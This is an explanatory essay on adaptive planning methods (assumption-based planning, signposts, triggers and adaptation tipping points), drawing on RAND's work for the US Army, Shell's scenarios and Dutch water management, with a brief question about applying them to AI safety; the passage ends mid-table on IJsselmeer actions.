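# Signposts and tipping points in adaptive planning, and their use in AI safety

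## Adaptive plans and their basic terms

Adaptive planning is a family of methods for making decisions whose results depend on a future nobody can predict well. Planners carry out part of the plan immediately. For the rest, they write down which observations should make them change the plan and what they will do in response. The methods developed mainly in defence, water management and transport, where investments last for decades and mistakes are expensive to undo.

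*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report by the American research institute RAND for the US Army, illustrates part of the idea with a picnic. The hosts want to eat outdoors but know that it may rain. Before any rain falls, they clear a space indoors for the table and chairs, assign people to carry things in, and move the barbecue under the eaves. They wait to carry things in until rain begins or looks imminent. They don't need to estimate how likely rain is, because the possibility alone is reason to prepare. Dewar and colleagues call such preparations hedging actions. A shaping action would be a step that kept the rain away, but the hosts have few ways to do that.

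### Deep uncertainty

The hosts could look up the chance of rain, but a government choosing flood defences for the year 2100 has no comparable number, and its experts may disagree about more than the probabilities. Planners call this deep uncertainty, which means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the future works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. The definition goes back to a 2003 RAND book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, and RAND's introductory web page on the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps its three parts. Any one of the three is enough to make a decision deeply uncertain, even if each expert is confident. If two engineers each trust their own model and reject the other's, the person who must decide still faces deep uncertainty.

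The textbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) divides uncertainty into four levels. At level 1, the past is a good guide and people don't measure the uncertainty, as with the daily post. Level 2 covers uncertainty that probabilities describe well, such as which supermarket queue will move fastest. At level 3, planners can list a few plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is. Keeping an umbrella in the car is a precaution against this kind of uncertainty. Level 4, the highest, is deep uncertainty, where there are very many plausible futures or nobody can specify them at all.

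More research does not necessarily move a problem down this scale. Walker (2015), in *Adapt or Perish*, argues that the uncertainties in most important strategic planning problems are unknowable now but will shrink with time. If so, a planner gains more by arranging to learn later than by making another forecast now.

The Channel Tunnel between England and France shows the risk of relying on a forecast. Marchau and colleagues report that most studies of future passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later its traffic was still below the forecasts.

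### Three kinds of plan

Planners who relied on those forecasts followed the traditional approach, which is to pick the most likely future, often by extending a trend, and find the best plan for it. At the picnic, this means setting everything out on the lawn because the forecast is for sun. If the forecast holds, no other plan does better. Walker objects that such a plan's performance can drop quickly even when the future differs only slightly from the predicted one.

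A static robust plan gives up some of that performance for safety. Planners list a range of plausible futures and look for one fixed plan with acceptable results in most of them. For the picnic, that might mean lunch in the dining room whatever the weather. The weakness of this approach is that the list may omit the future in which the plan fails. Marchau and colleagues note that people who write scenarios tend to stay close to business as usual.

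*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes an adaptive plan as containing a strategic vision, a commitment to some short-term actions, and a framework to guide later ones. It also points out that people with static plans still adapt to surprises, but ad hoc. The practical choice is therefore often between prepared and improvised changes.

An adaptive plan needs funding for monitoring and for keeping options open, and it fails if the evidence arrives too late or nobody acts on it. Marchau and colleagues accept that these methods add costs, but expect them to be worthwhile when uncertainty is deep, planners have many options, and the system is complex enough to surprise experts. When the probabilities are well understood or there are few options, planners can do nearly as well by making a forecast and choosing a plan based on it.

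### Signals and deadlines on one timeline

Most terms in adaptive planning concern timing, and one example with illustrative numbers can explain them all. A coastal town has a sea wall that meets the flood-safety standard until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. The town's engineers think this rise will take between 40 and 60 years. The town would then need a storm barrier, which takes 15 years to design and build.

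The signpost is the sea level at the town's tide gauge, which the engineers monitor to see whether the plan is nearing failure. The rise of 50 centimetres is the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which a policy no longer meets its stated objectives. The policy's sell-by date is the range of dates when it reaches that point across the scenarios, here year 40 to year 60. The lead time is the 15 years from the decision to build until the barrier works. Counting back from the sell-by date by the lead time gives the decision node, the last moment when the town can start on the barrier and still have it in time.

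The town wants to recognise its decision node before passing it, so it sets a trigger, which is a value of the signpost at which a pre-specified action starts. It also sets a lower value, the early signal, at which preparation starts. Suppose it chooses 30 centimetres for the trigger and 20 for the early signal.

| Point on the timeline | Rise in sea level | If the sea rises fast | If the sea rises slowly |
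|---|---|---|---|
| Early signal: begin studies and talk to residents | 20 cm | year 16 | year 24 |
| Trigger: commit to the barrier | 30 cm | year 24 | year 36 |
| Decision node: last moment to commit | about 31 cm (fast) or 37.5 cm (slow) | year 25 | year 45 |
| Adaptation tipping point: the wall no longer meets the standard | 50 cm | year 40 | year 60 |

Warning time is the time between a readable signal and the failure it warns of. The warning time from the trigger is 16 years if the sea rises fast and 24 if it rises slowly. Both exceed the lead time, so the trigger is early enough. The trigger is also a compromise, because in the slow future the town finishes its barrier nine years before it needs one. A trigger of 37 centimetres would remove most of that gap, but if the sea then rose fast, the town would spend more than four years behind a wall that no longer met the standard.

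Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, draw the same sequence in general form and add some complications. Each possible next step has its own lead time and so its own decision node. If the town could raise the existing wall in five years, it could put off that decision until year 35 even in the fast future, but a barrier started from year 25 onwards would not be ready in time. Waiting therefore removes the slowest options first. Decision-makers may also knowingly pass a node and accept missing their objective for a while. Real measurements fluctuate, which makes it harder to tell when a signpost has reached its value.

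Some failures come with little or no warning. Dewar and colleagues propose a test for deciding which preparations can wait. If a planner expects a warning early enough to complete the action, the action can wait for that warning. If no warning is likely, the action can still wait if people could carry it out soon enough after the failure to do some good. Otherwise, the planner should consider acting now. Carrying chairs indoors can wait because it takes only a minute. A storm barrier that takes 15 years to build could not wait if rising seas could be detected less than 15 years before the barrier was needed.

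Climate scientists use "tipping point" to mean a threshold in nature, past which a small further push sets off a large, self-sustaining change that is hard to reverse, such as the loss of an ice sheet. An adaptation tipping point is a property of a policy and its objectives. In the example, the sea rises at a constant rate throughout, including when it reaches the tipping point at 50 centimetres. The town council could move the tipping point without any change in the sea, by adopting a stricter safety standard that the wall would fail at 35 centimetres. The two kinds of tipping point can interact. If an ice sheet passed its threshold, every sea wall might still meet its standard on that day, but the sea would afterwards rise faster and the decision nodes would come sooner.

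Triggers and adaptation tipping points are also easy to confuse. Marchau and colleagues' glossary redirects "trigger point" to its entry on adaptation tipping points, but that entry places the trigger before the tipping point by more than the lead time. A town that waited until the tipping point to act would be 15 years late.

### Where the methods come from

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues trace the outlook back to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that governments should treat policies as experiments and keep learning from the results. Ecologists adopted a similar approach in the 1970s to manage ecosystems they only partly understood. In 1980 David Collingridge applied the idea to new technology. He argued that because nobody knows a technology's side effects while engineers are still developing it, people should make decisions about it that they can later correct, and should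 monitor its effects extensively.

Assumption-based planning, the method in the 1993 RAND report, turned this outlook into a five-step procedure for examining an existing plan. Its users look for load-bearing assumptions, which are claims about the future whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. They then identify which of these are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false within the period the plan covers. Planners use signposts in this method to monitor assumptions, rather than to detect a failing policy as the tide gauge in the example does. In 2001 Warren Walker and colleagues built on this method with adaptive policymaking, in which planners combine a basic plan with triggers and prepared responses.

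Dutch researchers started from a different question. They asked first under what conditions a policy would fail, and only then when it would fail. Jaap Kwadijk and colleagues introduced the adaptation tipping point for this purpose in 2010. Haasnoot and others later mapped alternative sequences of actions that could follow each failure. In 2013 they combined these sequences with adaptive policymaking and called the result dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

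None of these researchers could prove that their method works. Dewar and colleagues wrote that no short-term test could prove it, and that following one plan for many years could not either, unless somebody ran a competing plan alongside it. They settled for asking whether planners found the method useful. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues quote that passage and offer a trial application to a real Dutch water problem as initial evidence. Such evidence is reasonable for a young method, but it does not show how these plans fare once governments have to follow them.

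The two lines also differ in whether their plans protect one basic course or switch between courses. Haasnoot and colleagues draw this distinction in their 2018 paper on monitoring, where they class assumption-based planning and adaptive policymaking as protective and the pathways method as switching. With a protective plan, the town keeps its sea wall as the basic policy, watches the assumptions behind it, and holds pumps and sandbags ready in case an assumption fails. With a switching plan, it treats the wall as the first of several stages, each with its own tipping point, and works out beforehand whether a barrier, a higher wall or a retreat from the shore could come next. A switching plan requires more work from planners, who must check whether today's choice would rule out a later one, for instance by allowing new houses on the only land where a barrier could stand.

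Protecting a plan and preparing to switch plans differ in emphasis. Dewar and colleagues also wanted their method to help an organisation recognise when to drop one plan for another, and the pathways method adopted contingency planning from the earlier, protective method it grew out of. The difference still affects what planners monitor. Someone protecting a single course of action mostly needs to know whether its assumptions still hold, while someone planning to switch also needs to know how long the current course will last and how long the next will take to prepare.

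Plans for AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, also rest on assumptions about the future, including what AI systems will be able to do and when. Evidence about those capabilities can change within months, whereas people who plan armies and sea walls usually have years of warning. Which parts of these methods still work when the evidence changes that quickly?

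## The US Army's long-range plan and assumption-based planning

In the Army 21 planning exercise, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command tried to work out how the Army might have to fight up to 30 years ahead. The command writes the Army's doctrine, its official guidance on how to fight. Its planners originally extrapolated from existing trends. RAND began helping them in 1987, and two of its researchers, James Dewar and Morlie Levin, devised assumption-based planning to replace that method.

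### Why RAND replaced trend-based planning

Dewar and colleagues thought it sound to plan for the most likely future projected from trends when that future had about an even chance or better of coming about. Such planning is appealing because each feature of that future can be traced from the present. Thirty years ahead, however, the most likely of many possible futures may have a far smaller chance, so an army that prepares only for that future is probably preparing for the wrong one. Dewar and colleagues added that national security planners cannot accept large risks for large rewards, as businesses often do.

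The kind of uncertainty planners faced mattered more than how many years ahead they were planning. An army planning for next month knows its goals and only has to choose the means, while one planning for 2050 does not know what its goals will be. During the Cold War, US planners could assume that the Soviet Union would remain the main threat for another 10 to 20 years, so doubts about goals usually began about 25 years out. When Soviet power collapsed, goals became uncertain in the near term too, and the Army became interested in using assumption-based planning for much shorter plans.

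*Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept* (Ben-Horin and Schwarz, 1988) had already proposed that planners project the Army's needs over 10 to 15 years from its current doctrine, and separately compare contrasting visions of the world 30 to 40 years away. It left open where those visions should come from. *Assumption-based planning for Army 21* (Dewar and Levin, 1992) derived them from the Army's own assumptions, by identifying which might fail and describing the world that would follow.

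Planners who distrust a single forecast often prepare for a worst case instead. Dewar and colleagues objected that a worst case combines every threat, so if one threat disappears, planners can't tell which preparations to drop without redoing the whole plan. Their method ties each preparation to a particular assumption.

### Step 1: find the load-bearing assumptions

The method needs a written plan to start from. RAND chose the September 1990 draft of the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept, which described how the Army would fight over the following 15 years. The researchers read the documents, interviewed the officers who had developed the concept, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these explicitly and left eight implicit, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective in battle.

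They then asked which of the 23 assumptions were load-bearing. The concept assumed, for instance, that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal preparing for this, but it could follow the same concept if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The assumption about long-range weapons was load-bearing, because the concept depended on them. Dewar and colleagues print a sample of the list, in which only the implicit assumptions are arguably load-bearing.

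Planners can uncover implicit assumptions by looking for choices in a plan. If the plan stresses attack over defence, they can ask what the world would have to be like for that choice to be right. A promise to produce the best possible soldiers does not help, because no army would promise the opposite. For the same reason, the method failed on a ranked list of all the equipment the Army wanted. Planners had drawn up the list without regard to cost, and it covered almost any future, so it rested on almost no assumptions about which one would arrive.

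In 1995 the Army asked RAND to examine a newer concept, Force XXI. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed describe a more systematic search for assumptions in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*. They separated statements about the future world from statements about what the Army would do, largely by searching for the word "will", which appears more than 470 times in the main document. Then they tried to link each action to an assumption that would justify it. For example, the document called for better ways to prevent friendly fire but did not explain why this was becoming more urgent. The researchers inferred two implicit assumptions: that friend and foe would be harder to tell apart on a more thinly occupied battlefield, and that the public would tolerate fewer such casualties.

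Dewar and colleagues found 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions and sent them to 36 Army planning offices, of which 30 replied. Many of the planners rejected the explicit assumption that Asia would need the most attention. It was in the document because one person had suggested it in a comment on a draft. The replies also showed that several assumptions held for conventional war but not for other operations, such as peacekeeping, where the enemy may have no identifiable centre to attack. Dewar and colleagues called this the concept's most significant vulnerability. They noted that the Army already knew of the problem, but the exercise traced it to particular assumptions.

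### Step 2: find out which assumptions could fail

To find the vulnerable assumptions, RAND needed a list of things that could plausibly change in the next 25 to 30 years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately over several rounds so that no dominant person can sway the group. RAND used the method to collect a wide range of ideas rather than to reach consensus, which is its usual purpose.

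The researchers told each expert to imagine having been asleep for 30 years, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. The expert had to guess what the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting had become, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions, none of which could depend on the answer to another. The researchers were interested in the questions and never had to answer them. Asking whether the Soviet Union still existed, for example, would show that the expert thought it might not, and that its disappearance would matter to the Army. Not knowing what had happened in those 30 years also made it harder for the experts to extrapolate from current events.

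In the first round, the participants wrote their questions alone. In the second, they saw everyone's questions and each chose ten again. In the third, they ranked their own ten and explained how each question related to the Army's way of fighting. Sixteen people began and 14 finished. All of them worked at RAND, although almost half were serving Army officers on assignment there. Dewar and colleagues were confident that they had captured much of the relevant expertise, but they say that outsiders may do this step better than insiders. A small group from one institution is also a weak safeguard against shared blind spots.

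The researchers then looked for questions that suggested how one of the 23 assumptions could fail. They had no systematic procedure and relied on discussion. They kept four pairs, and the Training and Doctrine Command ran a three-day workshop that developed each into a detailed fictional world.

| Assumption in the Army's concept | Question about the world 30 years later |
|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? |
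| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have forces that could threaten the United States or its policies? |
| The new concept will cover most of the Army's operations | Has the Army taken on more domestic missions? |
| American long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been major breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? |

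Four is a small share of 23, and Dewar and colleagues warn against shortening such lists too early. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Planners could imagine this ending in several ways, including an invasion of Europe, a European request to leave, or pressure from American voters. In the end, the Soviet threat disappeared, a change that planners would not have picked as the most plausible.

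### Step 3: choose signposts that are clear and genuine

A signpost must be unambiguous, so that observers can tell what it means for the assumption, and genuine, rather than staged to mislead them. Dewar and colleagues illustrate deception with an enemy who sends false messages, a bank robber with an unloaded gun, and a buyer who insists that an offer is final.

Workshop participants found it fairly easy to choose signposts for the world in which American long-range weapons had stopped working. A rival would demonstrate a technology that defeated precision guidance or stealth, then supply it to its troops, and other countries would acquire it. Planners knew roughly how long armies take to put a demonstrated technology into service, so the first signpost would give them an approximate schedule for the rest.

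Signposts for the political worlds were harder to find. In one of these worlds, the United Nations had taken over America's role as the world's policeman. UN intervention in the next conflict might be the start of such a change or an isolated case, and Dewar and colleagues thought that even intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would be ambiguous. UN troops had recently deployed in Croatia, but that was a struggle within a country, so it was weak evidence of who would police conflicts between countries. The workshop participants also considered signs that the Army might turn towards domestic work, such as a worsening economy or violent unrest at home. They searched hard but found no single event that would clearly show this world arriving. Planners could only count the cases for and against, and use judgment to decide when there were enough.

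A UN intervention is hard to fake, but people can disagree about what it means. The technological signposts were easier to interpret, but a rival could fake them by staging or hiding a demonstration. Dewar and colleagues therefore expect most assumptions to need several signposts, and they advise planners to decide who will monitor each one. For example, the officers who write doctrine depend on an assumption about foreign weapons, but intelligence agencies are better placed to monitor it.

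In *Tomorrow's Army*, an independent critique, the military historian Echevarria (1998) applies the two tests to the years before the First World War and suggests that even good observers may fail to find a clear signpost. Military theorists then knew that modern rifles, machine guns and artillery had created a deadly zone of a thousand metres or more in front of a defender. They assumed that attackers with enough firepower could still cross it. Three wars between 1877 and 1905 tested this assumption, and armies sent observers. But terrain, training and leadership differed so much between the wars that the lessons remained unclear, and Japanese attacks with heavy artillery support often succeeded. There were many genuine signposts, but they wrongly supported the assumption, which still looked sound several weeks into the war on the Western Front.

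Echevarria also describes deception in weapons trials, the kind of evidence the Army 21 workshop found easiest to interpret. The arms dealer Basil Zaharoff repeatedly wrecked European trials of the Maxim machine gun through lies, bribery and sabotage. An army that watched those trials would have underrated the weapon.

Dewar and colleagues give no method for calculating how often a signpost will give a false alarm or miss a change it should detect. Researchers later developed one for triggers based on sea level.

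### Steps 4 and 5: shape the future and hedge against it

Before choosing shaping actions, planners must decide whether they want the assumption to hold. Participants in the workshop wanted American long-range weapons to stay effective. The main shaping action was to spend enough on research into countermeasures and into ways of defeating an enemy's countermeasures. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that this idea was not new to the Army, but the exercise connected the spending to an assumption that the whole concept depended on.

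More surprisingly, the participants judged the world where the Army had lost its global role to be preferable to their own. They therefore looked for actions that would bring it about, but found few because little in that world was under the Army's control.

Hedging takes more work, because planners have to treat a possible failure as certain and plan again for the world that follows. For the world without a global role, the participants redesigned the Army in three parts. A combat force of three to five divisions would fight abroad, a large body of reservists would assist and train civilians at home, and part of the full-time Army would train the reserves. Officers would rotate among the three. The hedging actions would be the steps the Army had to take now to keep this redesign possible later.

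A hedge can undermine a shaping action. For example, someone facing a wild animal may do best to stand still and look fierce. Backing away is a hedge because it gives a head start if the animal charges, but it may provoke the charge. Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners sometimes need to prepare such hedges in secret, or wait until the shaping action is clearly failing.

Spending on one kind of action also leaves less money for the other. Echevarria argues that armies before 1914 spent heavily on better guns to make their assumption about firepower hold, which left little for new ways of moving troops through a deep defence. They would need those methods if the assumption failed.

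RAND also had to decide how to handle several assumptions failing together. M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2ᴹ − 1 combinations, which is 15 for four assumptions and 1,023 for ten. Dewar and colleagues tell planners to consider each single failure and add a combination only if they can clearly show that it matters. Scenario Plus' *Book Review* objects that this is inadequate for complex safety-critical systems, because their designers dealt with the easy paths to failure long ago and a serious accident now takes five or more causes. The exception for important combinations only partly answers this objection, since planners may not notice that a combination matters until they have examined it.

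### The warning-time logic tree

An organisation soon has more shaping and hedging actions than it can afford at once. To decide which can wait, planners estimate how soon the assumption could fail, how well they could see the failure coming, and how long each action would take to have its effect. Dewar and colleagues draw the decision as a tree that starts with whether there will be any warning. If there will be, an action can wait as long as the warning time is longer than its lead time, just as the picnic's hosts can leave their chairs outside until it rains. If there will be no warning, the action can wait if it would still do some good after the failure. In every other case, planners should consider acting now.

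An example with invented numbers, based on the assumption about long-range weapons, can illustrate every branch. Suppose first that a rival would have to test its counter-weapon in the open eight years before its troops could use it. If the US Army needed four years to rewrite its doctrine and retrain its units, it could wait for the test and still finish four years before the rival's troops could use the weapon. But a new guidance system that took 12 years to develop would be four years late if work began only at the test, so the Army should consider starting on it now.

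Suppose the rival could keep the weapon secret until it was used in battle. Dewar and colleagues mention the surprise caused by anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Commanders could spread out their forces and change tactics within days of the first attack, so those changes could wait until the failure happened. They could not develop the new guidance system before the war ended, so the tree again leads to acting now.

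| Action | Lead time | Rival tests openly, eight years ahead | Rival keeps the weapon secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out forces and change tactics | days | wait for the test | wait until the failure |
| Rewrite doctrine and retrain | 4 years | wait for the test | consider acting now |
| Develop a new guidance system | 12 years | consider acting now | consider acting now |

The same assumption thus leads to different answers for different actions. A planner who cannot tell whether the rival would test openly can still use the table, because only the answer for doctrine and training depends on it. The word "consider" is also deliberate, because the planners identify what might be urgent and the organisation's leaders decide what to pay for.

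Because an expected warning may never come, Dewar and colleagues tell planners to count back from the earliest date when the assumption could plausibly fail. If it could fail in 2000 and the action takes five years, the organisation should start in 1995 even if no signpost has appeared, and should put the money into its long-term budget well before then. The town with the sea wall would follow the same rule if it committed to its barrier in year 25 regardless of its tide gauge readings.

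Counting back also shows that an assumption that could fail later may need action sooner. Suppose one assumption could fail in 12 years and its hedge takes three years to prepare, while another could fail in 20 years and its hedge takes 20 years to prepare. The organisation can wait nine years before it starts hedging against the first failure, but must start on the second today.

### Shell and the "Greening of Russia"

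The best-known example in the 1993 report comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, told the story in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*, and Dewar and colleagues retell it in their own terms. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment assumed that gas prices would stay as high as they had been in the previous decade. An informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35 percent of their gas and oil from the Soviet Union helped keep prices high. If relations with the Soviet Union improved, the Europeans might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would lower the price.

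Shell's planners wrote a scenario, the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and opened up to the West. For signposts, they looked for people who might lead such a change, and identified several possible leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and economists including Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. This signpost was easier to interpret than a UN intervention, because the planners had worked out beforehand what the rise of these people would mean.

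Shell hedged against the scenario simply because it was plausible. It worked to cut the cost of the Troll platform and, unlike its competitors, avoided investing too much in new oil fields or paying high prices for other oil companies. When the oil price fell, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. Its planners also foresaw that buyers and sellers might come to trade oil like any other commodity. A trading system generally takes years to design, so Shell started early and had one running by the time the price collapsed.

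Dewar and colleagues cite Shell's research into a cleaner, high-performance petrol, which it could sell at a higher price, as an example of a shaping action. The research is a shaping action if the assumption is worded in terms of Shell's own petrol prices, which the new fuel could help to keep high, but a hedge if it is worded in terms of the price of crude oil, which the fuel could not stop from falling.

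The story shows how the steps fit together, but it is weak evidence that they work. Schwartz had belonged to Shell's planning group, and he told the story after the outcome was known. He gives no details of how Shell responded once the signposts appeared, and Dewar and colleagues could only presume that it followed the plan. A fair test would also count the scenarios that did not happen even though their signposts appeared, and the changes for which Shell had no scenario.

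### Admitted limits and later changes

Dewar and colleagues concede that planners can never know whether they have found every load-bearing assumption. They address this by repeating the process, carrying the list over from one planning cycle to the next so that it tends to become more complete. This works best when the cycles are short compared with the pace of change. Echevarria argues that before 1914 new technology often arrived faster than armies could decide what to do about it, and that people are poor at examining the beliefs that guide their thinking.

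The method also leaves the hardest steps to judgment, including which events are plausible and how many ambiguous signs add up to a clear one. RAND's 1993 report holds that a plan made this way is only as good as the insight and care of its makers. No single plan could prove that the method works, but Army planners adopted it, and by the time of the Force XXI study it was the basis of the Army's redesigned long-range planning system. Its adoption shows that planners found the steps useful for thinking. But RAND carried out only the first two steps on Force XXI and left the rest to the Army, and the 1993 report gives no case in which an Army signpost appeared and changed a plan.

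In a 2002 book on the method, Dewar offers some indirect evidence. After RAND pointed out the assumption about long-range weapons, the Army changed its doctrine to stress the importance of keeping its lead, and the lead then became more secure. A successful shaping action would have this result, but the Soviet collapse could also have caused it.

Dewar keeps the same five steps in the book and writes in its preface that the fundamentals had changed little. He replaces the term "important assumption" with "load-bearing assumption" and redefines signposts. In 1993 a signpost showed that an assumption's vulnerability was changing. In the book it shows that the assumption is broken or dangerously weak, and that managers or planners need to act. This makes a signpost more like a trigger, although the definition does not require anyone to decide on the action in advance.

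The book also connects warning time more closely to the choice of signposts. The 1993 report discussed warning time mainly under shaping actions and in an appendix on time horizons. Dewar's chapter on signposts includes a section on the link between signposts and warning times, with a diagram of the relationship that also appears in the chapter on hedging.

One of Dewar's cases shows how soon an assumption can fail after planners notice it. In late 2000 his team noticed that a manufacturing company's plans all seemed to assume continued strong economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback, then agreed to think through a couple of downturns. The market turned before the company had finished.

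## The Rhine delta: tipping points and maps of pathways

Assumption-based planning tests the beliefs behind a plan. Dutch water researchers instead tested existing policies, such as keeping every dike at its legal strength.

The sea and the large rivers could flood two-thirds of the Netherlands, so the government plans its water management decades ahead using national climate scenarios. When scientists published new scenarios in 2006, officials had to revise regulations and plans based on the old ones. They wanted a method that would not require them to start again with every new projection.

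### How much change can a policy bear?

Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, took the existing Dutch policies for flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour, and looked for the amount of climate change at which each would stop meeting its objectives. They then used scenarios to estimate when each policy would reach this tipping point. Most studies of climate impacts instead start with a scenario, work out its effects on rivers and coasts, and end with possible responses. Werners, van Slobbe and colleagues, in *Turning points in climate change adaptation*, describe a wider shift from asking what climate change will do to asking whether it will make policies fail.

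Officials can use the answers more easily because they concern the officials' own work. A minister cannot tell whether to act this decade from a forecast that the sea will rise by 35 to 85 centimetres, but can from an estimate that current policy will work for another 30 to 50 years. Kwadijk and colleagues report that policymakers found it useful to see uncertainty expressed this way.

The study found that climate change was more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding. Engineers can raise dikes to prevent floods, but they can't increase the Rhine's flow in a dry summer. Water managers need that flow to push back and flush out the seawater that gets in through river mouths, sea locks and the ground. As the sea rises, more salt gets in, while climate change leaves less river water in summer to remove it.

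A six-year Dutch research programme on sea-level rise came to a similar conclusion in its final report, Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging's *Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026). The table gives some of the report's thresholds and when the sea could reach them in high- and low-emission scenarios.

| Concern | What happens | Sea-level rise | Likely dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh water | Managers run short of river water to fight salt in very dry summers | none needed | already |
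| Fresh water | Low-lying farmland needs twice as much river water in a dry summer to stay as fresh as now | 0.5 m | 2070–2100 |
| Fresh water | The rivers cannot both keep all the large freshwater bodies fresh and supply users | about 1 m | 2100–2200 |
| Drinking water | The IJsselmeer, a large lake, is regularly too salty for the Andijk intake in dry summers | 3 m | about 2200 or later |
| Rotterdam's harbour | Storm surge barriers close so often that operators struggle to run them | 0.6 m | soon after 2070 at the earliest |
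| Flood defence | Existing sluices and pumps cannot drain the IJsselmeer fast enough | under 0.5 m | before 2070–2100 |
| Flood defence | Higher dikes, new barriers and more sand on the coast still work | up to at least 3 m | until about 2200 or later |

Flood defence also has an early threshold, at the IJsselmeer, but the government can deal with it by adding pumps. The shortage of river water has no such remedy, and the Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging expects that people in the coastal provinces will have to live with saltier water whatever the government does.

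Pursuing one objective can affect when another reaches its tipping point, as in Rotterdam's harbour. Ships cannot pass while the Maeslant barrier, which protects the area from storm surges, is closed. Its operators could interrupt shipping less often by closing it only at a higher water level. The dikes behind the barrier would then have to be higher, and homes and businesses on the unprotected side of those dikes would be exposed to higher water.

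### From centimetres to dates

A threshold can be converted into a sell-by date using scenarios of sea level rise. Suppose a policy fails once the sea has risen 50 centimetres above its level in 2000, and the scenarios put the rise by 2100 at 35 to 85 centimetres. If the sea rises at a constant rate, the policy's sell-by date ranges from about 2059 in the fast scenario to about 2143 in the slow one.

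Scientists then publish new scenarios, in which the sea rises by 50 to 100 centimetres over the century. The same calculation now puts the tipping point between 2050 and 2100. Nobody has to study the policy again, because it still fails at 50 centimetres. *A history of futures*, a review of how Dutch water studies have used scenarios, also says that when new scenarios appear, planners need to update only the timing of a tipping point.

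The new range in this example is close to the Dutch meteorological institute's 2023 scenarios, in which the sea rises by about 50 centimetres by 2100 with low emissions and about 1 metre with high emissions. However, the Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging expects a rise of 50 centimetres between 2070 and 2100, while the example has it happening as early as 2050. The example's date is too early because it assumes a constant rate, whereas real sea-level rise accelerates.

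Thresholds are harder to separate from scenarios in practice than in the arithmetic. Whether there is enough fresh water depends on the rivers and on demand as well as on the sea. If summers are drier, the same policy fails at a lower sea level, so a single figure in centimetres cannot describe its tipping point.

The speed of sea level rise can matter as much as its height for flood defence. The Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging thinks that the current approach could in principle work for up to 5 metres of rise, provided the sea does not rise too fast. *The Impact of Extreme Sea Level Rise on the National Strategies*, a study of the same Dutch policies, warns that a faster rise could make flood defences harder to maintain. In the most extreme case that the Kennisprogramma considered, part of the Antarctic ice becomes unstable and the sea rises 2 metres by 2100 and more than 5 metres by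 2200. A new scenario of that kind could change the sea level at which the current approach stops working, as well as the date when the sea reaches that level.

Thresholds also depend on what people are willing to accept. *Adaptation Turning Points*, a briefing note from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), treats this as a question of values and adds that planners often overlook the option of accepting a change and adjusting the objective. The note uses "turning point" instead of "tipping point" to avoid confusion with tipping points in nature. An earlier Dutch report, *De klimaatbestendigheid van Nederland Waterland* (Jeuken, Kwadijk and van Waveren, 2008), used *knikpunten*, which means kinks or bends and is less likely to cause that confusion.

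### Defining success for the IJsselmeer

Planners can use a tipping point to work out when they will need something else, but not what that should be. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways is a ten-step method that covers both, which Haasnoot and colleagues tried on the IJsselmeer in 2013. It combines pathways, which set out the order of actions, with adaptive policymaking, which gave little guidance on that order but supplies the signposts, triggers and prepared responses needed to turn a map of pathways into a plan.

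The IJsselmeer is one of the main stores of fresh water in the lower Rhine delta. The IJssel, a branch of the Rhine, flows into it, and a dam called the Afsluitdijk separates it from the Wadden Sea. Water managers keep the lake low enough in winter to prevent flooding and full enough in summer to supply farms and flush out salt. Gravity drains the excess through sluices in the dam while the lake is higher than the sea.

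In step 1, planners describe the area and its uncertainties, and define success. The plan for the IJsselmeer would succeed if, over the next 100 years, there were no floods, shortages of fresh water were no more frequent than they already were (about once in ten years), and nature was not harmed. The condition about nature came from European Union directives on water quality and habitats.

Step 2 compares that definition with what would happen under current policy. Haasnoot and colleagues used Dutch scenarios that covered climate and society. In the Crowd scenario, temperatures rise by 1°C and summers become slightly wetter. In the Warm scenario, temperatures rise by 2°C by 2100, summer rain falls by 19 percent and winter rain increases by 14 percent. Across the scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population changes from 16 million to either 12 or 24 million.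 The comparison showed that the country would need more water from the lake in droughts, and that drainage would become harder in winter.

### Candidate actions and their sell-by dates

In step 3, the researchers listed two actions against flooding and ten to secure fresh water. Some of the ten increase the supply, by storing more water in the lake or letting the lake's level fall further in a drought, and the others reduce demand. In step 4, they estimated the effects, costs and sell-by date of each action.

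| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Flood safety** | | |
| Let the lake rise with the sea and raise its dikes | after 2100 | high |
| Keep the lake at its present level with large pumps | 2100 | moderate |
| **More fresh water** | | |
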